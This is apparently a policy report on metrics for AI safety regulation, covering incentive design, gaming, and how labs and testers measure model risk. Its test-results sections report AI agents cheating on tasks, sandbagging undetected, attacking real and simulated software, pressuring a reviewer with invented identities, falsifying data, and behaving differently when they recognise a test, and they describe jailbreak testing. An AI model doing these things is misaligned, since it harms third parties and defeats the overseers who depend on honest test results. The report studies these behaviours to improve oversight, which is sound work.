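The noisy metric beats the noise-free test score until rσ² reaches 90. If r is 1, that is a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, almost as large as the average score of 10 that a developer following the ideal plan would get. A metric with nearly this much noise still beats the test score because it encourages the developer to search as well as fix, and even a little searching is very valuable.

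Gibbons notes that a large company may also care less about risk than an employee does. If its risk aversion, r, is a hundredth as large, the standard deviation of the aligned metric's noise could be ten times as large before the test score became the better choice. If r is zero, the aligned metric is always the better choice. But the model leaves out other problems with noise. A noisy metric sometimes leads to a penalty for a careful developer, which is unfair, and the developer will probably appeal.

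A metric's value depends on the work it encourages, rather than on how closely it has tracked safety in the past. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, describes a persistent confusion between the two. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But if the company then pays managers for earnings, they neglect long-term investments, which matter to the share price but don't show up in this year's accounts. Similarly, AI test scores and true safety might both have improved as models improved, but that wouldn't show what developers would do once they could be fined for their scores.

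### Goodhart's law and gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any target. The usual summary is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) similarly notes that credit scores and exams change the behaviour of the people they assess.

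Suppose, for example, that the developer in the model finds a third kind of effort that raises the test score by 1 per unit and does nothing for safety, such as training the AI on questions that resemble the test. Then f = (1, 3, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). Half of the effort that the reward produces is now wasted, so the regulator's best incentive strength falls from 1 to 0.5, and the surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

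A regulator who hasn't noticed the gaming will leave the reward at 1. The developer then does 1 unit of fixing and 1 of gaming. Its score doubles from 1 to 2, but safety doesn't change, and the effort wasted on gaming uses up the whole surplus. If gaming were three times as effective, the developer would spend 5 to add 1 to safety, but its score would rise to 10, which would look like a great success from outside.

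Holmström gives two examples of this third kind of effort. Investigators found that 44 of 56 schools in Atlanta had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had taken part in correcting students' answers. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

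### Waiting times in English hospitals

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's 2006 article *What's Measured Is What Matters* describes how the British government, from 2001, rated each hospital trust in England from zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of trusts with bad ratings could lose their jobs.

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. Bevan and Hood accepted that some of the improvement was real.

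But they also collected evidence of gaming. Government auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the wait was measured only from when patients entered.

In the worst example, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients without falsifying anything. It did this by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight as a result.

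This kind of gaming does harm as well as wasting effort. If each unit of the third kind of effort in the model raises the score by 1 and reduces safety by 1, then f·g = 0 and the best reward is zero. A regulator would do better to publish the test score without attaching rewards or penalties to it, or to find another metric.

Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement came from gaming, because nobody had systematically audited the data. A regulator who rewards AI developers for closing incident reports quickly could face a similar problem. The average closing time would probably fall, but the regulator would struggle to tell from that whether engineers were working faster or closing difficult cases before they understood them.

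A hard cut-off such as four hours gives a hospital reason to treat a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes before one who has waited five hours, because the second patient no longer affects the figure. Gibbons describes managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They shifted shipments between years and paid early for services to produce steady growth. A reward that rises by the same amount for every point avoids this problem because there is no threshold to aim at, but it doesn't prevent gaming that raises the score itself.

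### When nobody outside can verify the measure

A regulator can attach a penalty to a noisy measure, though a weaker one, but can't attach any penalty to an unverifiable measure, because the developer can dispute the figure and a court has no way to settle the matter. In the example, a private log that tracked safety perfectly would be worth 5 if a court could confirm it. Otherwise it is worth zero as the basis of a fine, less than the crude test score.

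Employers often face this problem, and many rely on judgement. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that paid workers partly by the piece. About half of their pay was a bonus that depended on a supervisor's opinion of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. He also cites research which found that when a board paid its chief executive more than the current figures could explain, the company's later figures tended to be better. The directors apparently knew something that the metrics didn't measure.

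An informed assessor could play a similar role for AI. Someone who worked alongside a developer's safety team for months would know whether the team was searching seriously for unknown failures, even if the search produced no number. But it would be hard to base a fine on the assessor's opinion, and that opinion is worth little if the developer can choose a friendly assessor.

Promises that no court can enforce depend on reputation. Suppose a government department buys AI services and promises the developer a bonus if the department's own experts are satisfied with its safety work. Once the work is done, the department could save money by pretending to be dissatisfied. It will pay only if keeping the relationship is worth more than the bonus:

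largest credible bonus = yearly value of the relationship / interest rate

If the relationship is worth $10 million a year to the department and the interest rate is 5%, a bonus of up to $200 million is credible. A one-in-five chance each year that the relationship will end for some other reason, such as a change of government, lowers the limit to about $32 million. Likewise, a company will keep a voluntary safety commitment for as long as its reputation for keeping commitments is worth more than breaking this one. Gibbons gives the example of IBM, which promised for decades not to lay anyone off and abandoned the policy after demand for its mainframe computers fell.

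These arrangements also work less well when the two sides have different information about the work. Gibbons's basic model assumes that both can observe how good it was. If only the developer can, the department's experts may honestly reach the wrong conclusion, and the developer may not believe they were honest.

Combining judgement with a formal metric can reduce the distortion that the metric would cause on its own. It can also make the department less tempted to break its word, because the metric provides part of the incentive and the promised bonus can be smaller.

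A regulator can also pay for better verification. Suppose an auditor with access to the developer's logs could turn the private record into a metric that would stand up in court, with rσ² equal to 10. Replacing the test score with this metric would raise the surplus from 0.5 to 2.5, so the audit would be worth paying for if it cost less than 2. If the audited metric were so noisy that rσ² was 90, the replacement would gain nothing.

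### Where the model may be wrong

**The regulator may not know f.** The example assumes that searching is three times as valuable as fixing, but nobody has measured that ratio. Suppose the regulator reverses the weights, designs a noiseless metric with g = (3, 1), and expects a surplus of 5. The developer would do 3 units of fixing and 1 of searching, and the true surplus would be 1.

*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) studies how to learn the weights from data. Comparing outcomes with scores gives the wrong answer, because each score is a noisy measure of the effort behind it. Zuo instead uses differences in the rewards that contracts offer developers. These differences change developers' effort without affecting the noise, so they can be used to estimate what the effort achieves. But this method requires someone to observe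 the true benefit, at least roughly, and there are no outcomes to compare for a disaster that has never happened.

Some of the disagreement about f concerns values, which more data wouldn't settle. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend choosing a metric by first deciding which interpretation of a broad concept suits the situation, then turning that interpretation into something measurable. In many of their simulations of bank lending, a lender that equalized the share of each group receiving loans gave disadvantaged people loans they couldn't repay, so a metric that looked fair left the people it was supposed to help worse off.

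Uncertainty about f is a reason to keep the reward simple. Dütting and colleagues explain that the theoretically best contract requires perfect knowledge of costs and probabilities, and that small errors in these can change it. That contract can also pay less for a better result. In their example, the party offering the contract can expect to gain 3.5 from the best contract and 3 from the best simple one, which pays a fixed share of the results. Giving up 0.5 for a rule people can understand seems reasonable.

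**Developers do some safety work without a reward.** The formula assumes effort is zero without a reward, so a reward can only increase it. Holmstrom and Milgrom drop this assumption. Engineers may search for unknown failures because they care about safety or find the work interesting. A reward for fixing known failures can lead them to spend less time on that search.

Suppose each extra unit of fixing reduces searching by c units. Safety then gains 1 from the fixing and loses 3c from the reduced searching. If the test score is noiseless, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best reward of 1 − 3c, which is zero when c is one third. If c is larger, any reward for the test score does harm.

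In the extreme case, each day spent on one task is a day taken from the other. A team that does 10 days of safety work a month whatever happens might spend 2 on fixing and 8 on searching. The fixing adds 2 to safety and the searching adds 24, for a total of 26. Even a tiny reward for the test score gives the team a reason to spend all 10 days on fixing, which adds only 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder in a hurry would neglect courtesy, advice and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract.

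This is probably the most serious objection to attaching large penalties to narrow metrics. Its strength depends on how much unrewarded searching developers do now. If a developer does none, the penalties can't reduce it, and the original formula applies.

**Risk may matter less than the formula implies.** The formula predicts weaker incentives where results depend more on luck. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that researchers have found no convincing evidence of this, and that in a range of occupations incentives are stronger where risk is higher. The threshold of 90 in the example is therefore an illustration, and a regulator shouldn't use it to reject a noisy metric. The value of alignment doesn't depend on this part of the model.

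**Metrics and targets change over time.** The model has one period, and the regulator announces the metric before it starts. But a regulator who sees a good score this year may demand a better one next year. A developer that expects this has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Concern for its future reputation gives the developer a reason not to hold back.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, analysed how these pressures interact with distorted metrics and found that a stronger ratchet effect or more distortion may call for a stronger financial incentive. For distortion, this is the opposite of what the one-period formula suggests. New models also change f and g, so a test that once required real safety work may become easy to pass without any.

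### Combining, rotating and withholding metrics

The regulator in the example can reward both metrics instead of choosing one. The reward for the precise test score can then motivate fixing, so the reward for the noisy metric only has to motivate searching. The table shows the best surplus from each option when nobody can game the test.

| Cost of noise, rσ² | Test score alone | Aligned metric alone | Both |
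|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.63 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 190 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

At 90, either metric alone is worth 0.5 and the two together are worth 0.91. By Holmström's 1979 principle, the noisy metric deserves some weight because it carries information about searching that the test score lacks. Here it gets about a tenth of the weight on the test score. If the developer can game the test in the way described earlier, the combination is worth 0.70, compared with 0.25 for the test score alone.

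These gains depend on choosing the right weights, which again requires knowing f. A developer facing a published index will work on whichever component is easiest to improve. Adding five more tests of known failures wouldn't help much, because none of them would reward looking for new ones.

Competitors' results can be an additional signal. If a new way of attacking chatbots raises every developer's failure rate in the same month, comparing each developer with the others removes some of the bad luck from the assessment. Holmström warns that such comparisons discourage cooperation. A developer that discovers the attack first might keep it secret and let its rivals' scores get worse.

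Rotation means the regulator has several metrics but uses only some at a time, and developers don't know which until they have done the work. Suppose an auditor can measure both fixing and searching but can afford to check only one each year. It could toss a coin and double the reward for whichever it checks. The developer's expected reward for each task is the same as if the auditor had checked both, so a developer that doesn't mind risk will do the same work, and auditing will cost half as much.

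Holmström points out that randomizing rewards is a mistake in the basic one-task model, since it adds risk without improving effort. With several tasks, the extra risk can be useful because a cautious developer will work on everything that might count. Randomizing suits a regulator best when safety requires both kinds of work together, when the developer has no strong preference between them, and when measurement errors are small. It can't help with work that nobody can measure, because the developer will know that such work will never count.

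Changing metrics also makes it harder to see trends. If an auditor checks how well a developer fixes problems one year and how well it searches for them the next, nobody can tell whether the developer has improved at either. A regulator could keep one or two metrics the same each year for comparison and rotate the rest, but developers would game the unchanged metrics to some extent.

A regulator could go further by withholding part of the metric, publishing the kinds of harm it will assess but keeping the test cases, scoring weights or dates secret. A developer can't train for questions it hasn't seen. Bevan and Hood also suggested making hospital assessments less predictable and auditing the data properly. But secrecy becomes less effective over time because each assessment gives the developer some idea of what the next one will contain, so the regulator has to keep writing new material.

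A secret metric is also harder for the public to verify, because outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions they haven't seen. A developer that fails will ask for the questions to challenge the result. The regulator can publish each set of questions after using it so that people can check past results, but then it can't reuse those questions.

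## Test results as a measure of safety

Safety tests can give a regulator figures before a model has hurt anyone. A tester gives the model tasks under chosen conditions and records what it does. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the reports they release alongside new models. Governments also run tests, and the best-known government tester is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

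Some tests measure which harmful tasks a model can do, and others measure how well its safeguards stop people from misusing it. Testers also look for unrequested actions by an agent, and occasionally run trials to measure how much a model helps real people.

### How testers produce a score

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, shows how many choices go into a score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the simulated network of a fictional research company, with no deliberately planted way in. The agent starts on a computer with hacking tools but no login. It has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator of the research systems.

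| Step | What AISI did | What an outsider needs to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | Picked an attacker who takes over a company's network | The published description |
| Write the task | Built the network and set the goal | A copy of the network |
| Configure the model | Switched off its safeguards against hacking | The developer's permission |
| Grade the output | Checked whether the agent got the hash | The record of each run |
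| Compare with a threshold | Left developers to apply their own | The developer's definition and its reasoning |

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone has to decide how many systems are enough and whether a simulated network counts.

Repeating a test is easiest when the questions are public and anyone can buy access to the model, but it still costs money. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running one large collection of tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. Scores also depend on the test's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave wrong scores for the model on a public health test, and the company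 corrected them 19 days later after finding a misconfiguration. Outsiders with access to the model could have caught that mistake, but not a similar one in a test that needs a private network or a model without safeguards.

### Dangerous capabilities

AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but took longer, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the 12 attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this test is at least 78%.

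This doesn't mean it would break into 78% of real companies. Only automated software defended the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agent reach internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

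The result is even weaker evidence about harm from ordinary use, because AISI switched off safeguards that the public versions of these models have. It shows what such a model could do for someone who stole it or got past the safeguards.

A successful break-in proves that an agent is capable of it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence because the agent may only have needed more time or better tools. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. Developers usually want a low score on these tests because a high one can oblige them to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, so the easiest way to game the test is to run it half-heartedly. The model could also hold back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, without its monitors detecting it.

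Test results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's collection of short hacking problems, but completed a simulated 32-step intrusion in only 2 of 10 attempts. These results are compatible because a small chance of failure at each step compounds over a long attack. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete all 32 in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete them in about 72%. A modest improvement in a model's basic skill can therefore greatly raise its score on a long task while barely changing its score on a short one.

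### Three time horizons from the same runs

The scoring rules can matter as much as the tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, summarizes a model's ability to do software work as a time horizon. It gives the model tasks that take skilled people anywhere from minutes to many hours, and finds the length of task that the model completes half the time. A curve like this one relates success to length:

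chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates that differ only in how they treat the cheating.

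| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure |

The estimates vary so much partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If k is 0.7, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete a 16-hour task about 44% of the time, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours about 88% of the time. Of the five longest tasks, the first model would complete roughly two and the second roughly four.

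Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly, but it can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did, though the skill needed to find and exploit a loophole is worrying. Discarding attempts that involve cheating leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

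METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. If a law had required extra safeguards above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on the scoring rule. Such a law would need to fix the rule in advance and specify how to identify cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so the problem isn't confined to one model.

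### Resistance to misuse

Tests of resistance to misuse measure whether a model refuses harmful requests when a user tries to trick it into complying, which is called jailbreaking. A simple metric is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, but the result depends on where the attempts came from. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it than a new one. OpenAI points this out, and took half of the prompts from an attacking program it hadn't used in training.

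An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 tries. A developer that reports only the rate per attempt therefore makes its safeguards seem much stronger than they would be against a persistent attacker. The security company Gray Swan instead estimated how often at least one of 15 attacks on an agent would succeed, when the attacks were instructions hidden in material such as web pages. Its estimates were 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

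AISI instead measures safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safety rules in general. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase (equivalent to a rise from 10 minutes to almost seven hours). Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varied widely.

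Expert time has advantages as a metric. Its meaning is obvious, and the developer doesn't control it. The experts can also change their methods as the safeguards change, so training a model on last year's attacks won't improve the result much. The test is run with safeguards switched on, so it is closer to ordinary use than most tests of dangerous capability.

However, only the first person to use a jailbreak has to spend time finding it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and posts it online, everyone else can copy it in seconds until the developer blocks it. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could sharply cut the time experts need, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The metric also depends on the experts' skill. If they improve from one year to the next, a safeguard that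 takes them five hours to beat in both years has become stronger. Publishing the successful jailbreaks would let outsiders check the result, but it would also help attackers.

### Unwanted behaviour by agents

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, but the volunteer refused.

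| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The share of runs with unsanctioned actions was about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one GPT-5.6 Sol run had such actions, so the data is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so the total overstates how widespread the behaviour was.

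Nobody can calculate a rate for ordinary use from these figures. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and said it couldn't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The test does show that the behaviour is possible, and it happened on the real internet.

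AISI then simulated the situation, using other language models to produce the responses of every website and tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The models' filters were off again.

The system card that OpenAI published on 3 September 2026 gives a lower figure from AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, with malicious behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The two figures may come from different versions of the simulation, or measure different things. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500 (0.4%). Because a small change in wording cut the rate by a factor of 30, a reported rate means very little without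 the exact instructions.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In one, the company planted a tempting shortcut next to a nearly impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this zero is limited evidence about other tasks. Both rankings can be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehavior and still engage in another. But if a developer could choose which test to publish, it could make either model look safer.

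In the test closest to ordinary use, both models used simulated tools to redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had previously given to coding agents. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, in 34 cases for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). These rates are far below AISI's 29.2%, mostly because the tasks were everyday work not designed to provoke an attack. Still, a rate of 0.063% means about 630 flags per million tasks. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers', and the counts include only what the monitor recognized.

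### Controlled trials with people

A model that answers difficult biology questions may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The most direct way to test this is a randomized trial in which some people get help from AI and the rest do the same work without it.

In one such trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In the group with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group that could use only the internet.

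The result is reassuring, but the numbers are small. Allowing for chance, AI could have lowered the success rate by up to about 9 percentage points or raised it by up to about 6, which would nearly double it. A trial would need around 630 people to have a good chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. The group with AI also did slightly better on most individual tasks, though chance could explain this too. AISI's first trends report, from December 2025, was less reassuring. According to the government's summary, AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach.

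Trials measure what people achieve with a model that they couldn't achieve without it, which automated tests leave out. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how humans and AI interact.

The main drawback of trials is that they are slow. A trial can take months to plan and run, and by the time the results come out, developers have released better models. The 153-person trial provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026, and its volunteers weren't terrorists with money and years to work. It would be a mistake to treat its results as lasting proof that the technology is safe.

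### When a model recognizes the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving roughly the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Models increasingly notice signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a task that looks designed to tempt them. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples. The figure was 50.6% when the model was set to reason for longest. The share of samples in which it recognized a test could be higher, since a model may do so without writing it down.

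Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers will see a rate of 1%. If it recognizes 95% of them, they will see 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. If it recognizes all of them, it will get a perfect score whatever the true rate is.

When a model can recognize tests, a regulator also learns less from a pass. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when watched. A safe model would pass the test 99% of the time. If a model that behaves well only when watched would pass just 20% of the time, a pass lowers the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If it would pass 95% of the time because it recognizes most tests, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.6%.

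Apollo similarly said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, given how often the model recognized a test and how little time Apollo had. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes a network is fake may attack it because it thinks nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly believes that, the 29.2% would be a much weaker guide to its behavior in real life. But a model can wrongly believe it is in a simulation, and that belief does not protect the company whose server it enters. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but according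 to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults slightly reassuring, because a company that can detect cheating and concealment would probably detect worse things too. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding more, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

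Using real past tasks helps make a test realistic, as in OpenAI's test with its employees' work. When the company asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's imitation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Even so, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI counted only the cases in which neither model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated recognition of the test therefore doesn't explain its better result, though unstated recognition still could.

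Some behaviour appears only once a model is in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the model's most concerning behaviour emerged afterwards, during monitored use inside the company.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. When it seemed that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

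Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that a system of thresholds is a measurement model for that risk. Social scientists use measurement models to connect something they can't observe, such as a prisoner's risk of reoffending, to things they can, such as past convictions. Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which used test scores and the results of attacks by testers, among other observable indicators, to sort models into numbered safety levels.

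Thresholds treated this way can be checked for reliability and validity, like other measurements. Reliability means that two teams would put the same model at the same level, and METR's three time horizons suggest that they might not. Validity means that a higher level indicates more risk. Kasirzadeh gives several reasons to doubt this. A policy that assesses models one at a time can miss the risk from several models that are each below the threshold but work together. It can also miss indirect harm, such as an arms race that a new model sets off. The definition of a catastrophe also contains numbers, such as thousands of deaths, that nobody had rigorously justified.

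The levels rank models by how dangerous they are supposed to be, but they don't measure how much the danger differs. A model at level 3 could be twice or a thousand times as risky as one at level 2. A regulator can reasonably require more safeguards at level 3, but it would have no basis for setting a fine in proportion to the level.

Kasirzadeh also warns about false negatives, where a developer puts a dangerous model at too low a level and releases it with weak protection. The developer chooses the tests, interprets the results, and saves money if the level is low. Kasirzadeh proposes linking a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models. This would give the developer a reason to test harder, but someone else would first have to establish the correct level.

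### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models, and many benchmarks are described as measuring safety. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues checked what these benchmarks measure. They combined many models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each model, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Several benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated strongly. A developer could therefore improve its results on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

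A benchmark that correlates closely with general capability is a poor way to judge a developer's safety work. The benchmark may still be accurate, since more capable models may really make fewer false statements. But if the correlation is 0.9, general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in scores between models, and everything else, including chance, accounts for the other 19%. A regulator could instead compare each model with others of similar capability. If a model scores 82 and similar models average 80, its developer would get credit for 2 points, although a difference that small may be noise.

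Scores on other safety benchmarks can get worse as models become more capable. A model with more general knowledge usually knows more about dangerous subjects too, so its score on a test of dangerous knowledge gets worse unless the developer addresses this. Combining both kinds of benchmark in one safety index would partly cancel out the effect of capability, and the total would depend mainly on how many of each kind the index included.

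Even supporters of testing accept most of these criticisms. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. But he thinks tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called test results among the best evidence on the safety of AI models.

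The main argument for tests is that they can reveal risks before release. Weidinger and colleagues point out that engineers simulate aircraft before anyone flies in them, and that risks found before release are cheaper to fix. A count of incidents at real companies couldn't have warned about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability before someone used it to attack a company. Zero Energy gave that warning, and British officials responded by telling organizations to reassess their defences.

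Testers can also repeat a test under the same conditions, which nobody can do with an incident. GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% attack rate may be a bad estimate of how often it would attack outside the simulation, but GPT-5.6 Sol attacked far less often in the same simulation. A regulator can still use that comparison even if neither rate is accurate outside the simulation, provided that neither model recognized the simulation more often than the other.

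Weidinger and colleagues recommend checking test results against what happens after release and changing the tests that predict badly. OpenAI could do this with GPT-6 Astra, because it now monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers let the model use tools. If OpenAI also ran its simulation on a sample of customers' tasks before each release, it could publish the predicted rate of serious flags and, a few months later, the observed rate. An auditor would still have to check the observed rate.

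## Measures of what developers do

Besides testing a model for safety, a regulator can assess the company behind it by checking whether the company has published a safety framework (a policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks), kept its commitments, disclosed its practices, hired safety staff and protected its models from theft. These metrics measure precautions rather than harm, so they are proxies for safety outcomes. Outside groups usually combine them into scorecards.

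### How a scorecard is built

Building a scorecard means choosing criteria, collecting evidence, finding graders and setting weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how much judgement this takes. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, now grades nine AI companies twice a year.

It has 37 indicators in six domains. Most cover practical matters, such as whether outside experts can test a model before its release. One credits companies that endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. People would disagree about whether that endorsement is a safety practice or a political opinion.

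The institute gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means everyone chose a C or the experts split between B and D.

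Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

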